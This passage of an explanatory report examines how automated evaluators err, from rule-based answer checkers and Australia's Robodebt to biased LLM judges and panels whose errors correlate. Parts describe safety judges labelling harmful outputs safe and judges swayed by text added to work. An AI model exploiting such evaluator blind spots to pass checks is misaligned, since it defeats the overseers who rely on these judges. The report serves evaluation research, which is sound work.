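The tolerance is 0.05 for a key of 500, so 501 fails, but it is exactly 1 for a key of 10,000, so 10,001 passes. When Xin added or subtracted 1 from correct answers, the cascade rejected all 1,081 altered answers with keys below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with keys of 10,000 or more. The other three configurations rejected every altered answer. For a key of 1,000,000, the same formula would accept any answer within 100 of the key.

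The formula treats any small relative difference as rounding. That is reasonable for a measured distance but wrong for the number of ways to seat guests at a table, where 10,001 is a different answer from 10,000. The cascade accepted every altered answer that was a large number and rejected every one that was a small number, so its overall acceptance rate of 16.0% does not reflect random errors.

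### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme followed similar steps with people who had received welfare benefits. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and, according to Mortgage Business, an Australian trade publication, raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each.

The benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, and recipients reported their earnings fortnightly. The scheme took the tax office's figure for a person's annual earnings, spread it evenly over the fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the person appeared to have hidden income and been overpaid.

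The rule set wrongly assumed that people earn the same amount every fortnight. Someone who earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the next 13 has an annual income of A$26,000. Dividing that by 26 assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, which makes the person's 13 truthful reports of zero income look false.

Suppose a simplified benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Anna works for the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims the benefit for the second half. She correctly receives 13 payments of A$500. But the rule treats her as earning A$1,000 in each of those fortnights, which would have entitled her to only A$50. It therefore produces an overpayment of A$450 each time and a total debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

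Ben has the same job for the same 13 fortnights, but he claims the benefit only while he is working and reports no income. He was entitled to nothing, so he owes all A$6,500 that he received. The rule calculates his debt as A$5,850, the same as Anna's, because it uses an annual total, which doesn't show when the money was earned.

A mismatch between the average and the reports was still a reasonable ground for asking questions. Before Robodebt, the welfare department mostly used mismatches that way. Its staff looked into a case and could ask the employer for pay records before deciding whether there was a debt. Robodebt removed most of that work and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they didn't reply or no longer had the records, the department could use the average to calculate the debt.

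The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by former judge Catherine Holmes, examined how this happened. In the report's preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes calls averaging "without other evidence" a "patently unreliable methodology" for deciding whether someone is entitled to a benefit.

People had objected from the beginning. Schneider, in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, notes that the inquiry found the scheme was known from its inception to conflict with social security law. Government lawyers had warned about averaging in 2014, before the scheme started. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in the department, raised her concerns with its head in 2017. That year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears appeals against benefit decisions, ruled in several cases that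 an average could not prove a debt. An appeal could have led to a binding public ruling, but the department didn't appeal and kept averaging for everyone else. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated in 2017. It criticized how the department treated people, but accepted that the debts were accurate given the information the department had. The department had done the arithmetic correctly, but with incomplete information.

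The scheme ended after Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court and the government conceded in November 2019 that the debt was unlawful. According to APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator, in 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologized. The inquiry's report came out in July 2023, eight years after the scheme began.

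### Typed answers in Texas

The Texas Tribune reported in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* (Menchaca, 2026) that in September 2026, about 27,200 Texas students gained credit on state reading and English tests after content experts reviewed typed answers to questions that ask for a number, a word or a phrase. The Texas Education Agency, which runs the tests, gave the example of a student who types "ferst" when the answer is "first".

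The Texas Education Agency told The Texas Tribune that the automated scoring engine Texas introduced in December 2023 had graded none of these answers. The agency's *Technical Digest 2023–2024* supports this, because it lists the engine's tasks on these tests as short and extended constructed responses, in which students write explanations or essays. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) covers a separate dispute over those written answers.

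Software using a list of acceptable answers probably marked the typed answers. The agency said that its experts look for answers that "may not fit neatly into the original rules". An earlier guide for teachers, the Texas Education Agency's *Accompanying Guide to New Question Type Samplers*, shows typed answers with a score but explains that practice tests leave constructed responses unscored because people mark them by hand. Neither source states outright that a program applied the rules. But the list would have caused the same error either way, because a person who followed it to the letter would also have rejected "ferst".

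The Texas Education Agency already knew that its rules would miss good answers. Its presentation *STAAR* (2023) describes a fixed order in which the agency scores the typed answers, has staff and contractors review them, adjusts the scores, and then reports them. According to its *STAAR RLA Content Development Update* (2024), the reviewers look at every unique answer. They gave credit for "heciprocal" and "RCIPROLA", evidently attempts at "reciprocal", and for "limited" as another name for a subjective point of view. In 2026, however, the extra credit came after the state had published preliminary school ratings on August 14.

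The 27,200 students account for 1.7% of the more than 1.6 million exams that the experts reviewed. Calculating the false reject rate would instead require the number of correct typed answers. The agency lowered no scores, so any false accepts remained. Even a small share of exams can change a rating that has cut-offs. Nine schools and five districts got a higher rating, including a Galveston middle school that had a D before its score rose six points to 75. In Texas, five failing years in a row at one school can lead to a state takeover of its district.

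### How well the case for rules holds up

People who prefer rules to more complicated evaluators can point out, with some justification, that anyone can read a rule, that it treats identical cases identically, and that it is easy to fix.

Rules are easy to inspect. The off-by-one errors come from a single number in the cascade. The flaw in averaging was visible without a large study, and government lawyers saw it before the first debt notice went out. But inspection helps only if the people who can change a rule act on what they find, and the people it judges often can't see it. Even researchers may lack the details they need. Xin found that the two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of rewrites, and notes that benchmark scores are almost never published with the configuration that produced them.

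Consistency can do both harm and good. Anna and Ben got the same debt because the rule looked only at what they had in common. If human staff had decided each case, some would probably have asked Anna when she stopped working. But consistent errors are also easier to find and undo. Once Texas decides that "ferst" deserves credit, it can find every student who typed it. The Australian government could cancel every debt that relied on averaging without first working out who owed what. Undoing the scattered errors of hundreds of human markers would mean marking everything again.

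Repairs can be very easy. If Math-Verify's default setting handled spacing and punctuation properly, its score on Xin's rewrites would rise from 79.9% to about 98.6%. Rules for grading answers in words are harder to repair because there are endless ways to phrase or misspell an answer, which is why Texas has people review these answers. A looser rule can also accept wrong answers, as the cascade's tolerance does.

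Another option is to keep the rule and recheck what it rejects. This suits answer checkers because nearly everything they accept is correct. Xu and colleagues trained a small language model, TinyV, to recheck only the answers that Prime Verifier rejects. According to Gupta and Joshi, this makes each training step take about 6% longer, although the share of wrong answers that TinyV accepts is unreported. Texas's review also can only add credit, so neither method would catch a false accept like 10,001.

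Rewriting the formula could not have fixed Robodebt, because an annual income of A$26,000 doesn't show which fortnights Anna worked. The department needed her pay records, but the scheme was designed to avoid the work of requesting them from employers.

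## Where model-based judges depart from human graders

Rule sets grade written answers poorly and can't mark essays. A model-based judge can, because a language model will read any text and give a verdict on it. But nobody wrote down the conditions its verdict depends on. Lawyers could see the mistake in Robodebt's averaging rule by reading it, whereas people find a model-based judge's mistakes mostly by comparing its verdicts with those of human graders.

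### Building a judge

A developer builds a judge by writing a prompt that contains instructions, the work to be graded, and usually a rubric, which lists the qualities to look for. For OpRaise's May 2026 report *AI in University Assessment*, a Cambridge-led team of psychologists and AI researchers tried 27 prompts on each of three models. The simplest prompt described the model as an experienced examiner at a named university. The fullest added the marking rubric, the usual distribution of marks, and an instruction to justify parts of the evaluation before giving a mark.

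The developer also chooses the form of the verdict. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) describe three options in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. In direct assessment, the judge gives one piece of work a score. In pairwise comparison, it reads two pieces and picks the better one. In rubric-based evaluation, it answers yes or no for each criterion on a list, such as whether a medical response tells the patient to seek urgent help, and a program turns the answers into a score.

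In the last step, aggregation, a developer might average the marks of several judges, or convert thousands of pairwise verdicts into a ranking with a formula like chess's Elo system. Both methods only work if a program can read the judges' replies. In Jain and colleagues' study of feedback on student programs, about 9.7% of the verdicts were missing because the replies didn't fit the required format.

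### Order, length and formatting

Researchers test whether order affects a judge by showing it the same two answers twice, with their positions swapped. If only quality matters, the judge picks the same answer both times. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, the judges picked whichever answer came first in 16.4% of comparisons of overall quality, and whichever came second in 5.4%. The effect varies widely between models. Among the 21 judges Norman and colleagues tested, the best showed almost no order effect, while the worst picked one position about 69% of the time.

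The order in which a judge sees two answers probably matters most when they are different but about equally good. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no order effect in five judges and calls the problem negligible, but its test used pairs of identical answers and allowed ties, so a judge only had to detect that the answers matched. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was among the most order-sensitive judges in Norman and colleagues' study, where the answers differed.

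Soumik also measured the effects of length and formatting. In the length test, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. In the formatting test, the answers had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other used markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. An unbiased judge should have called every pair a tie. The scores below are the share of pairs in which the judge picked the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it picked the other.

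| Judge | Longer answer | Formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it is reasonable. Soumik had two people judge 30 of the formatting pairs, and they chose the formatted answer 57% of the time. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, but the other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human figure is rough because there were so few pairs, so the judge at 73% may not be far from human taste, but the one at 97% clearly is. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict reduced the formatting scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.60 and 0.49. Soumik recommends the more direct remedy of removing the formatting before the judge sees the answers.

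The length effect does not mean that these judges ignored content. Soumik also cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, which made the full version better, and each of the five judges chose the full version at least 88% of the time. The bias causes problems when length is the main difference between two answers. In *PRIMEAPE*, when human raters called a pair a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

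Estimates of the length effect also depend on how researchers measure it. Llama 3.3 70B strongly favoured longer answers in Soumik's test and in *PRIMEAPE*, but showed almost no length effect under the single pairwise prompt that Norman and colleagues used. A published figure for a model is therefore a poor substitute for testing the judge with the prompt it will be given and the kind of work it will grade.

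### Favouring its own writing

A model may rate its own answers highly because it is biased or because the answers are good. Pombal and colleagues separated these explanations by using criteria that a program can check, such as an instruction to use no commas. They counted how often the judge passed an answer on a criterion it had actually failed. They divided this rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

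When judging how well responses followed instructions, the 12 judges had ratios from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were clearly above 1. The effect was larger when judges predicted whether a program would pass its tests. Most were more lenient with their own programs, and GPT-5's ratio was about 20. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts overall, so that ratio probably reflects a large multiple of a very small rate. The leniency may also arise because a model that misreads a problem when writing a program is likely to misread it the same way when checking the program.

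Self-preference can still affect a ranking. Pombal and colleagues compared each judge with a majority vote of five models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded on criteria that require judgement. Self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points out of 100, and GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points. In a separate experiment, the bias was much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they saw one at a time.

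*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Answers from other models in the judge's family got about the same advantage. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. These results suggest that the bias comes from a resemblance in the writing or reasoning, rather than from seeing a name.

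Some models favour their own answers when judging, while others are biased against them. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models compare their own answers with others that two benchmark models had scored as equally good. They counted how often each judge picked its own answer in both presentation orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat did so 74% of the time, compared with a baseline of 43% for a typical answer in comparisons between other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19% of the time, compared with a baseline of 42%. Overall, eight models favoured their own answers, nine did the opposite, and three showed no clear bias.

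Subtracting the figure for other models probably doesn't remove a judge's general preference for long or formatted answers, though Yang and colleagues say it does. Their baseline counts each pair of other models' answers in both directions, so one answer's win is the other's loss. The average therefore reflects how often the judge makes a firm choice, not which kind of answer it chooses. A judge that tends to pick long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour itself. Some of what researchers call self-preference may therefore be a preference for length or formatting.

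### Marking 761 psychology essays

The OpRaise study tested three judges on 761 undergraduate psychology essays that already had official marks out of 100. The essays were volunteered by 125 students and came from 87 assignments at three British universities. Examiners had awarded and moderated the marks between 2022 and 2025. The judges were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all current in April 2026. The team used 153 of the essays to find the best prompt for each model, then ran those prompts on the whole collection. The final results slightly overstate the models' performance because they include the essays used to choose the prompts.

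The team also combined the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models. The table compares these combined marks with the human ones. The degree bands are the British classes of First, Upper Second, Lower Second, Third and Fail. Weighted kappa measures agreement after allowing for chance and counts large disagreements more heavily. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

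| University | Essays | Same degree band | Average gap in marks | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

Across all 761 essays, this works out at about 44% placed in the same band by the AI and the human markers. University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, which announced the results, reports that the team suspects the range of grades explains the differences between universities. The range was narrowest at Cambridge, where all the essays were written in exam halls, and widest at Manchester Metropolitan, where they were all coursework. A judge that gives everyone a middling mark will land in the right band more often when most essays are middling. But the range of grades can't be the whole explanation, because a narrow range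 normally lowers the correlation between two markers, and the AI and human rankings correlated best at Cambridge (0.65, against 0.36 at Manchester Metropolitan). The type of assessment or the consistency of the human marking may matter too.

The judges tended to give middling marks. On average, every model scored essays that a human had marked at 75 several points lower, and those marked at 50 several points higher. AI and human marks matched, on average, somewhere between the upper 50s and low 60s. Some of this would happen with any second marker who agreed imperfectly with the first. Essays that the first marker put at 75 would on average get less from the second, because some of those 75s were generous.

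The spread of the marks is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on picking out essays with extreme human marks. OpRaise divided the spread of each model's marks by the spread of the human marks. The ratio was below 1 for every model at every university, ranging from 0.47 for Gemini at Cambridge to 0.82 for Claude at Nottingham. Telling the models about the problem in the prompt didn't fix it, and neither did combining their marks.

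With a ratio near 0.5, a judge might halve every essay's distance from 60. An essay worth 74 would then get 67 and lose its First, which starts at 70, while an essay worth 36, a fail, would get 48 and pass. A university could correct this by stretching the marks out again, but that wouldn't change the order of the essays, and the judges often rank them differently from the examiners.

The AI marks also tended to be higher for essays that were longer or had more varied vocabulary, more complex sentences or more words that link ideas. Human marks had almost no relationship with these features. The associations with AI marks were mostly small. Range of vocabulary had the strongest association with the combined marks, mainly because of Gemini and Claude. These are correlations in essays that students had already written, so they don't show that a student could gain marks by swapping in longer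 words.

A university that checked only whether the marks were repeatable would miss these problems. When the team had each model mark 100 essays again over five days, Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. The models also agreed better with each other than with people. Weighted kappa was above 0.74 for every pair of models, and at least two of the three chose the same band for over 99% of the essays, though all three did so for only 56%.

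OpRaise notes that human examiners often agree only moderately about essays, so the official marks are an imperfect reference. It also reports that the combined AI marks at Cambridge came close to the level of agreement that universities expect between two examiners. Still, ordinary disagreement between examiners wouldn't explain why all three models squeezed the marks towards the middle and gave more credit for vocabulary. OpRaise recommends that a person always decide the final mark, but says AI could be useful as a second marker, with a large gap between the two marks prompting another look at the essay.

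### Approving nearly everything

The university essays had marks from across the scale, so the judges could be either too generous or too harsh. In Jain and colleagues' study, from the National University of Singapore and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, the judges mostly erred by accepting bad outputs, with sensitivity mostly above 96% and specificity mostly below 25%. AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, the Singapore team's summary, describes such a judge as "essentially rubber-stamping everything".

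The 14 models that wrote the feedback also judged it. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, spending about 200 hours on five of them. They counted feedback as invalid if it made an incorrect suggestion or referred to code that wasn't in the program. All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid items, and only 2% were caught by all 14.

Bad feedback was hard to spot because the judges had to work out what the student was trying to do, what the program actually did, and whether the suggested change would fix it. Feedback can sound sensible even when the change it suggests wouldn't work. The prompt may also have made approval more likely, since it attributed the feedback to a teaching assistant and gave an example in which the feedback was valid. But it included a warning that the feedback might be invalid and an instruction to find the student's mistakes first.

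Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest judge. It caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. In a batch of 1,000 items, 75 of them invalid, it would catch about 40 invalid items but also reject about 150 valid ones. Its Youden's J of 0.37 is higher than that of a typical judge in the study, but its overall accuracy on this batch would be only about 82%, so a team choosing judges by accuracy would reject it.

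Judges that accept too much usually make a model look better than it is, but individual judges can also underrate a model. Experts rated 92.8% of the feedback from one model, Qwen Coder Plus, as valid. The judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%, so the largest error was an underestimate. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier and the task is narrow, so the figures don't describe judges in general.

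### A rubric that fails from inside

Developers often use rubrics to make verdicts more disciplined and easier to explain. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) examined whether a judge's verdicts follow its rubric. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers to 500 difficult user questions with those of a baseline model. Their rubric had five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The judge compared the answers on each criterion, considered how much each mattered for the question, and then gave an overall verdict.

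Scores on most pairs of the rubric's five criteria had correlations above 0.93, so knowing one score was nearly enough to predict the others. If the rubric works, the scores should measure different things. A long answer, for example, might do well on completeness and badly on conciseness. Even a perfect judge would produce some correlation, because models that are good at one thing are often good at others. But correlations this high between criteria that can conflict suggest that the judge's five scores mostly reflect one general impression.

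The overall verdict should also follow from the criteria. Feuer and colleagues tested this by fitting a formula that predicts the verdict from the five scores:

verdict = b₀ + b₁·correctness + b₂·completeness + b₃·safety + b₄·conciseness + b₅·style + remainder

The fitting procedure chooses the weights b₀ to b₅ that make the remainder as small as possible. The remainder's share of the variation in verdicts is the part the criteria don't explain. Feuer and colleagues also tried a more flexible formula, with squared scores and products of pairs of scores, and used whichever formula fitted better.

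The unexplained share was 26% for GPT-4o-mini and 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. For QwQ-32B, it was 52% with written-out reasoning and about 60% without. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, it was 71% with reasoning and 87% to 90% without. In that last case, knowing all five scores would help very little in predicting which answer the judge would prefer overall.

Not all of this is due to the judge. The rubric allowed the weights to change from question to question, since safety matters more in a medical question than in an arithmetic one, but the formula used the same weights throughout, so even a sensible change of weights would count as unexplained. Feuer and colleagues also recorded "no preference" when they couldn't extract a verdict from the output, which would add noise for judges that often broke the format. Both could account for some of the remainder, but they don't obviously explain why it was more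 than three times as large for one judge as for another that used the same rubric.

None of this is visible in the published ranking. Arena-Hard Auto converts the verdicts into Elo-style ratings, and after that conversion the criteria explained almost 100% of the variation in the ratings. A ranking averages over hundreds of questions, so it can be stable even if single verdicts are erratic, but it can still reflect a consistent preference for something outside the rubric. Anyone who uses the individual verdicts, for instance to tell a student why an answer lost marks, also has to deal with the noise.

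Feuer and colleagues studied one benchmark and four judges that are now old. But their check takes little extra work, because it uses only scores that the judge has already produced. It can show whether the stated criteria account for a verdict, but not whether the verdict is right.

### Judging harmful answers

AI developers also use judges to decide whether a model has given a harmful answer when it should have refused. Here a false accept is a harmful answer that the judge labels safe. Some of these judges agree well with people. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests for undesirable behaviour in AI models, six annotators checked a judge's labels on 90 answers. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.71 between the judge and a person and 0.76 between two people.

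A judge can agree with human graders on most answers and still err mostly in one direction. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 answers, but in 13 of the 14 disagreements it had called a harmful answer safe. In *SARSteer* (2025), a judge agreed with people on 90.8% of 500 answers, but it called 43 safe answers harmful and missed only three harmful ones. The two judges have similar agreement rates, but the first makes models seem safer than they are and the second makes them seem more dangerous. Errors can also be concentrated in one subject. The automated evaluator in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) agreed with people on 89% of 600 answers but missed a third of the harmful ones about biology.

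The largest of these human checks, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), tested four specialised safety judges on the kind of material they face when researchers try to make a model misbehave. It used 6,642 answers from four open-weight models, produced with several methods of attack. People rated each answer from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the study counted 3 or more as harmful when comparing these ratings with the judges' verdicts.

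On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the model-based judges were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. They had agreed closely with people when developers validated them on more ordinary answers. Garbled text from some attacks, differences in style between models, and the difficulty of some subjects combined to make the judges' accuracy unpredictable. Someone can also deliberately manipulate a judge by adding text that changes the verdict without improving the work.

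The study labelled only answers that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This made the test unusually hard, because it removed most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The four judges would probably score better on a full set of answers. The study also can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed.

The selection does show how often StrongREJECT's flags were wrong. People in the study rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers as harmful, or 22%. Some attacks make this problem worse by producing up to 10,000 answers to a single request. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it will flag about ten of 10,000 answers even if the model never gives a harmful one. A researcher who counts the attack as successful after a single flag would then wrongly report that the model is dangerous.

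## Why shared errors do not average out

Errors even out over many decisions only if they are independent, so that a mistake in one case doesn't make a mistake in the next any more likely. One evaluator's errors are not independent, because whatever misleads it once will mislead it again on similar work. Even if an evaluator gets only 5% of its verdicts wrong, collecting more verdicts from it gives no protection against the errors they share.

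A short formula shows how much depends on independence. Write σ² for the variance of the error in one decision, which measures how widely the error spreads around its average. Write ρ for the correlation between the errors in any two decisions, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. The variance of the average of N errors is

σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/N]

As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first stays at ρ. If ρ is 0, the variance falls to σ²/N, so a large N makes the average very predictable. If ρ is 1, the variance is σ² however many decisions there are. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) applies the formula to several judges scoring one candidate and concludes that averaging removes noise but not what the judges share. The algebra is the same for one evaluator deciding many cases.

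### A million decisions

Suppose an agency makes a million decisions, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. It should expect 50,000 wrong decisions. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 218, so the total will almost certainly fall between 49,000 and 51,000, and the agency can plan how many staff it needs to handle appeals.

Now suppose that all million decisions rest on one assumption. There is a 95% chance that it is true and no decision is wrong, and a 5% chance that it is false and all of them are. The average number of errors is still 50,000, but the actual number is always either zero or a million.

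| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Average number wrong | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 218 |
| 0.01 | 50,000 | about 21,800 |
| 1 | 50,000 | about 218,000 |

In the middle row, even a correlation of 0.01 makes the total 100 times less predictable. A correlation that small can arise from uncertainty about the evaluator's exact error rate. If the rate is equally likely to be 4% or 6%, the agency should expect 50,000 wrong decisions, give or take about 10,000, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.002. The agency could reduce that uncertainty by checking a sample of the decisions, but not by making another million.

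Most real evaluators fall between the extremes, because a false assumption usually causes errors only in some cases. Robodebt's income averaging, for example, did no harm to people with steady earnings but repeatedly gave wrong results for people with irregular work.

Independence also has a limited benefit. It makes the total predictable, but 50,000 people still get a wrong decision.

### What a panel of judges should add

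The usual remedy is to have several judges grade the same work and take a majority vote or an average. The reasoning goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. The theorem assumes that voters err independently and that each has the same chance of being right, which is above one half. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches certainty. If judges err independently and each is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is right about 78% of the time, a vote of nine about 90%, and a vote of 101 more than 99.99%.

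Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence premise "notoriously violated". They prove a different theorem with the more modest conclusion that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, they argue that independence and competence are in tension. One possible reason is that voters often become competent by learning from the same evidence, and evidence that misleads one of them is likely to mislead the rest.

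To find out what a panel with correlated errors is worth, one can ask how many independent judges would give an average with the same variance. Setting the formula above equal to σ²/n, with k judges and a mean correlation of φ between their errors, gives the effective number of votes:

n = k/(1+(k−1)φ)

When φ is 0, every judge counts as a full vote, and when φ is 1, the whole panel counts as one vote. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, so judges with a correlation of 0.5 provide at most two effective votes. Arbuzov gives the example of twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their scores removes bias about as well as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would, but it still cuts random noise to 29% of one evaluator's. The average therefore looks much steadier than one evaluator's score but is almost as biased.

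### Nine judges, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, each model decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. One hundred people also labelled each pair, and their most common label served as the reference judgement.

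The nine judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, so the panel had 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. Its majority verdict was right on 72.0% of the pairs. Kohli also simulated nine judges who voted independently but had the same error patterns as the real ones on easy, medium and hard pairs. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time.

All nine judges gave the same label on 319 pairs, and that label was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). If the judges' errors had been independent, the error rate on unanimous verdicts would have been only about 0.02%. A team that sent only split votes to a person for checking would miss all 29 errors. All nine judges were also wrong on another 22 pairs, but they did not all give the same wrong label.

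Kohli repeated the test on three more sets of 1,000 items. SNLI has the same task as the first set, MNLI, but different sentences. The task in AlphaNLI is to choose which of two explanations fits a story, and the task in RewardBench is to choose which of two chatbot answers is better.

| Test | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
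| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Attempts to fix the panel achieved little. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels barely changed the number of effective votes, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. Giving more accurate judges more weight, or estimating each judge's error pattern statistically, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the independent one. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone improved the panel's accuracy on MNLI.

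The human labels make the shared errors look somewhat larger than they are. If most of the 100 people chose the wrong label, nine judges who chose the right one would count as nine simultaneous errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that random noise in the reference looks exactly like an error shared by every judge. Such noise probably affected some of Kohli's 51 pairs, because on 22 of them fewer than half the annotators agreed on any label. But it can't explain the whole result. The panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, and it had the fewest on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers.

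The 94% is also rough, because each of the three difficulty levels mixes harder and easier pairs. With ten levels, difficulty explained 13.5% of the gap on MNLI, compared with 6.8% with three. All four tests involve choosing from a few fixed answers, so the figures may not carry over to marking essays or reviewing code. The nine models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Why a panel can still be worth having

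A panel with two effective votes has half the error variance of a typical member, so it can beat the average judge even if it loses to the best one. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) combined three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, to check answers to factual questions. On one of three question sets, the panel's chance-corrected agreement with human graders was 0.763, compared with an average of 0.736 for its members and 0.627 for GPT-4, a larger model that cost at least seven times as much to run. Kohli describes this as a comparison with the average judge, but the panel also narrowly beat its best member on two of the three sets.

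Larger panels give mixed results too. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product data and estimated that they provided about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges had only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes when each verdict counted as either right or wrong. The same panels were worth 2.3 to 3.75 human labels when the aim was to reproduce how human opinion divided on each item. A panel's effective number of votes therefore depends on the task.

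Li and colleagues also found that choosing the most accurate judges doesn't produce the best panel. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the strongest judges with weaker ones that made different mistakes raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. But they used human labels to choose the replacements, and Kohli's study also needed labels to pick the best single judge. Without labels, a team can't tell which judge is best, so a panel is a reasonable default. A team that has labels should compare the panel with each member before paying for all of them.

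### Do different models make different mistakes?

Evidence from hundreds of models suggests that the overlap in Kohli's panel is not unusual. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. In a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, two wrong models chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

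Many questions have one especially tempting wrong answer, so part of the overlap beyond what random choice would produce may come from the questions rather than from similarity between the models. The cause makes little difference to someone using one model to check another, because the second model misses the shared mistake either way.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the analysis adjusted for company and other shared features. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same link between accuracy and similar mistakes in 130 models. It grouped models by accuracy and compared those from different developers, using a measure that subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Both studies used multiple-choice questions,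 and their models date from early 2025 or before, so they don't show whether the trend has continued.

Shared mistakes distort the scores that judges give. Kim and colleagues tested using a judge's own answers as the answer key. A weaker model's score is too high because it gets credit for wrong answers that match the judge's, while a stronger model's score is too low because it loses credit for right answers to questions that the judge gets wrong. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 others and found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. A judge can therefore be biased even when it didn't write the answers it scores.

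Choosing judges from different companies seems an obvious solution, but it may achieve little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim, which they call false agreement. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate of false agreement is

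p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

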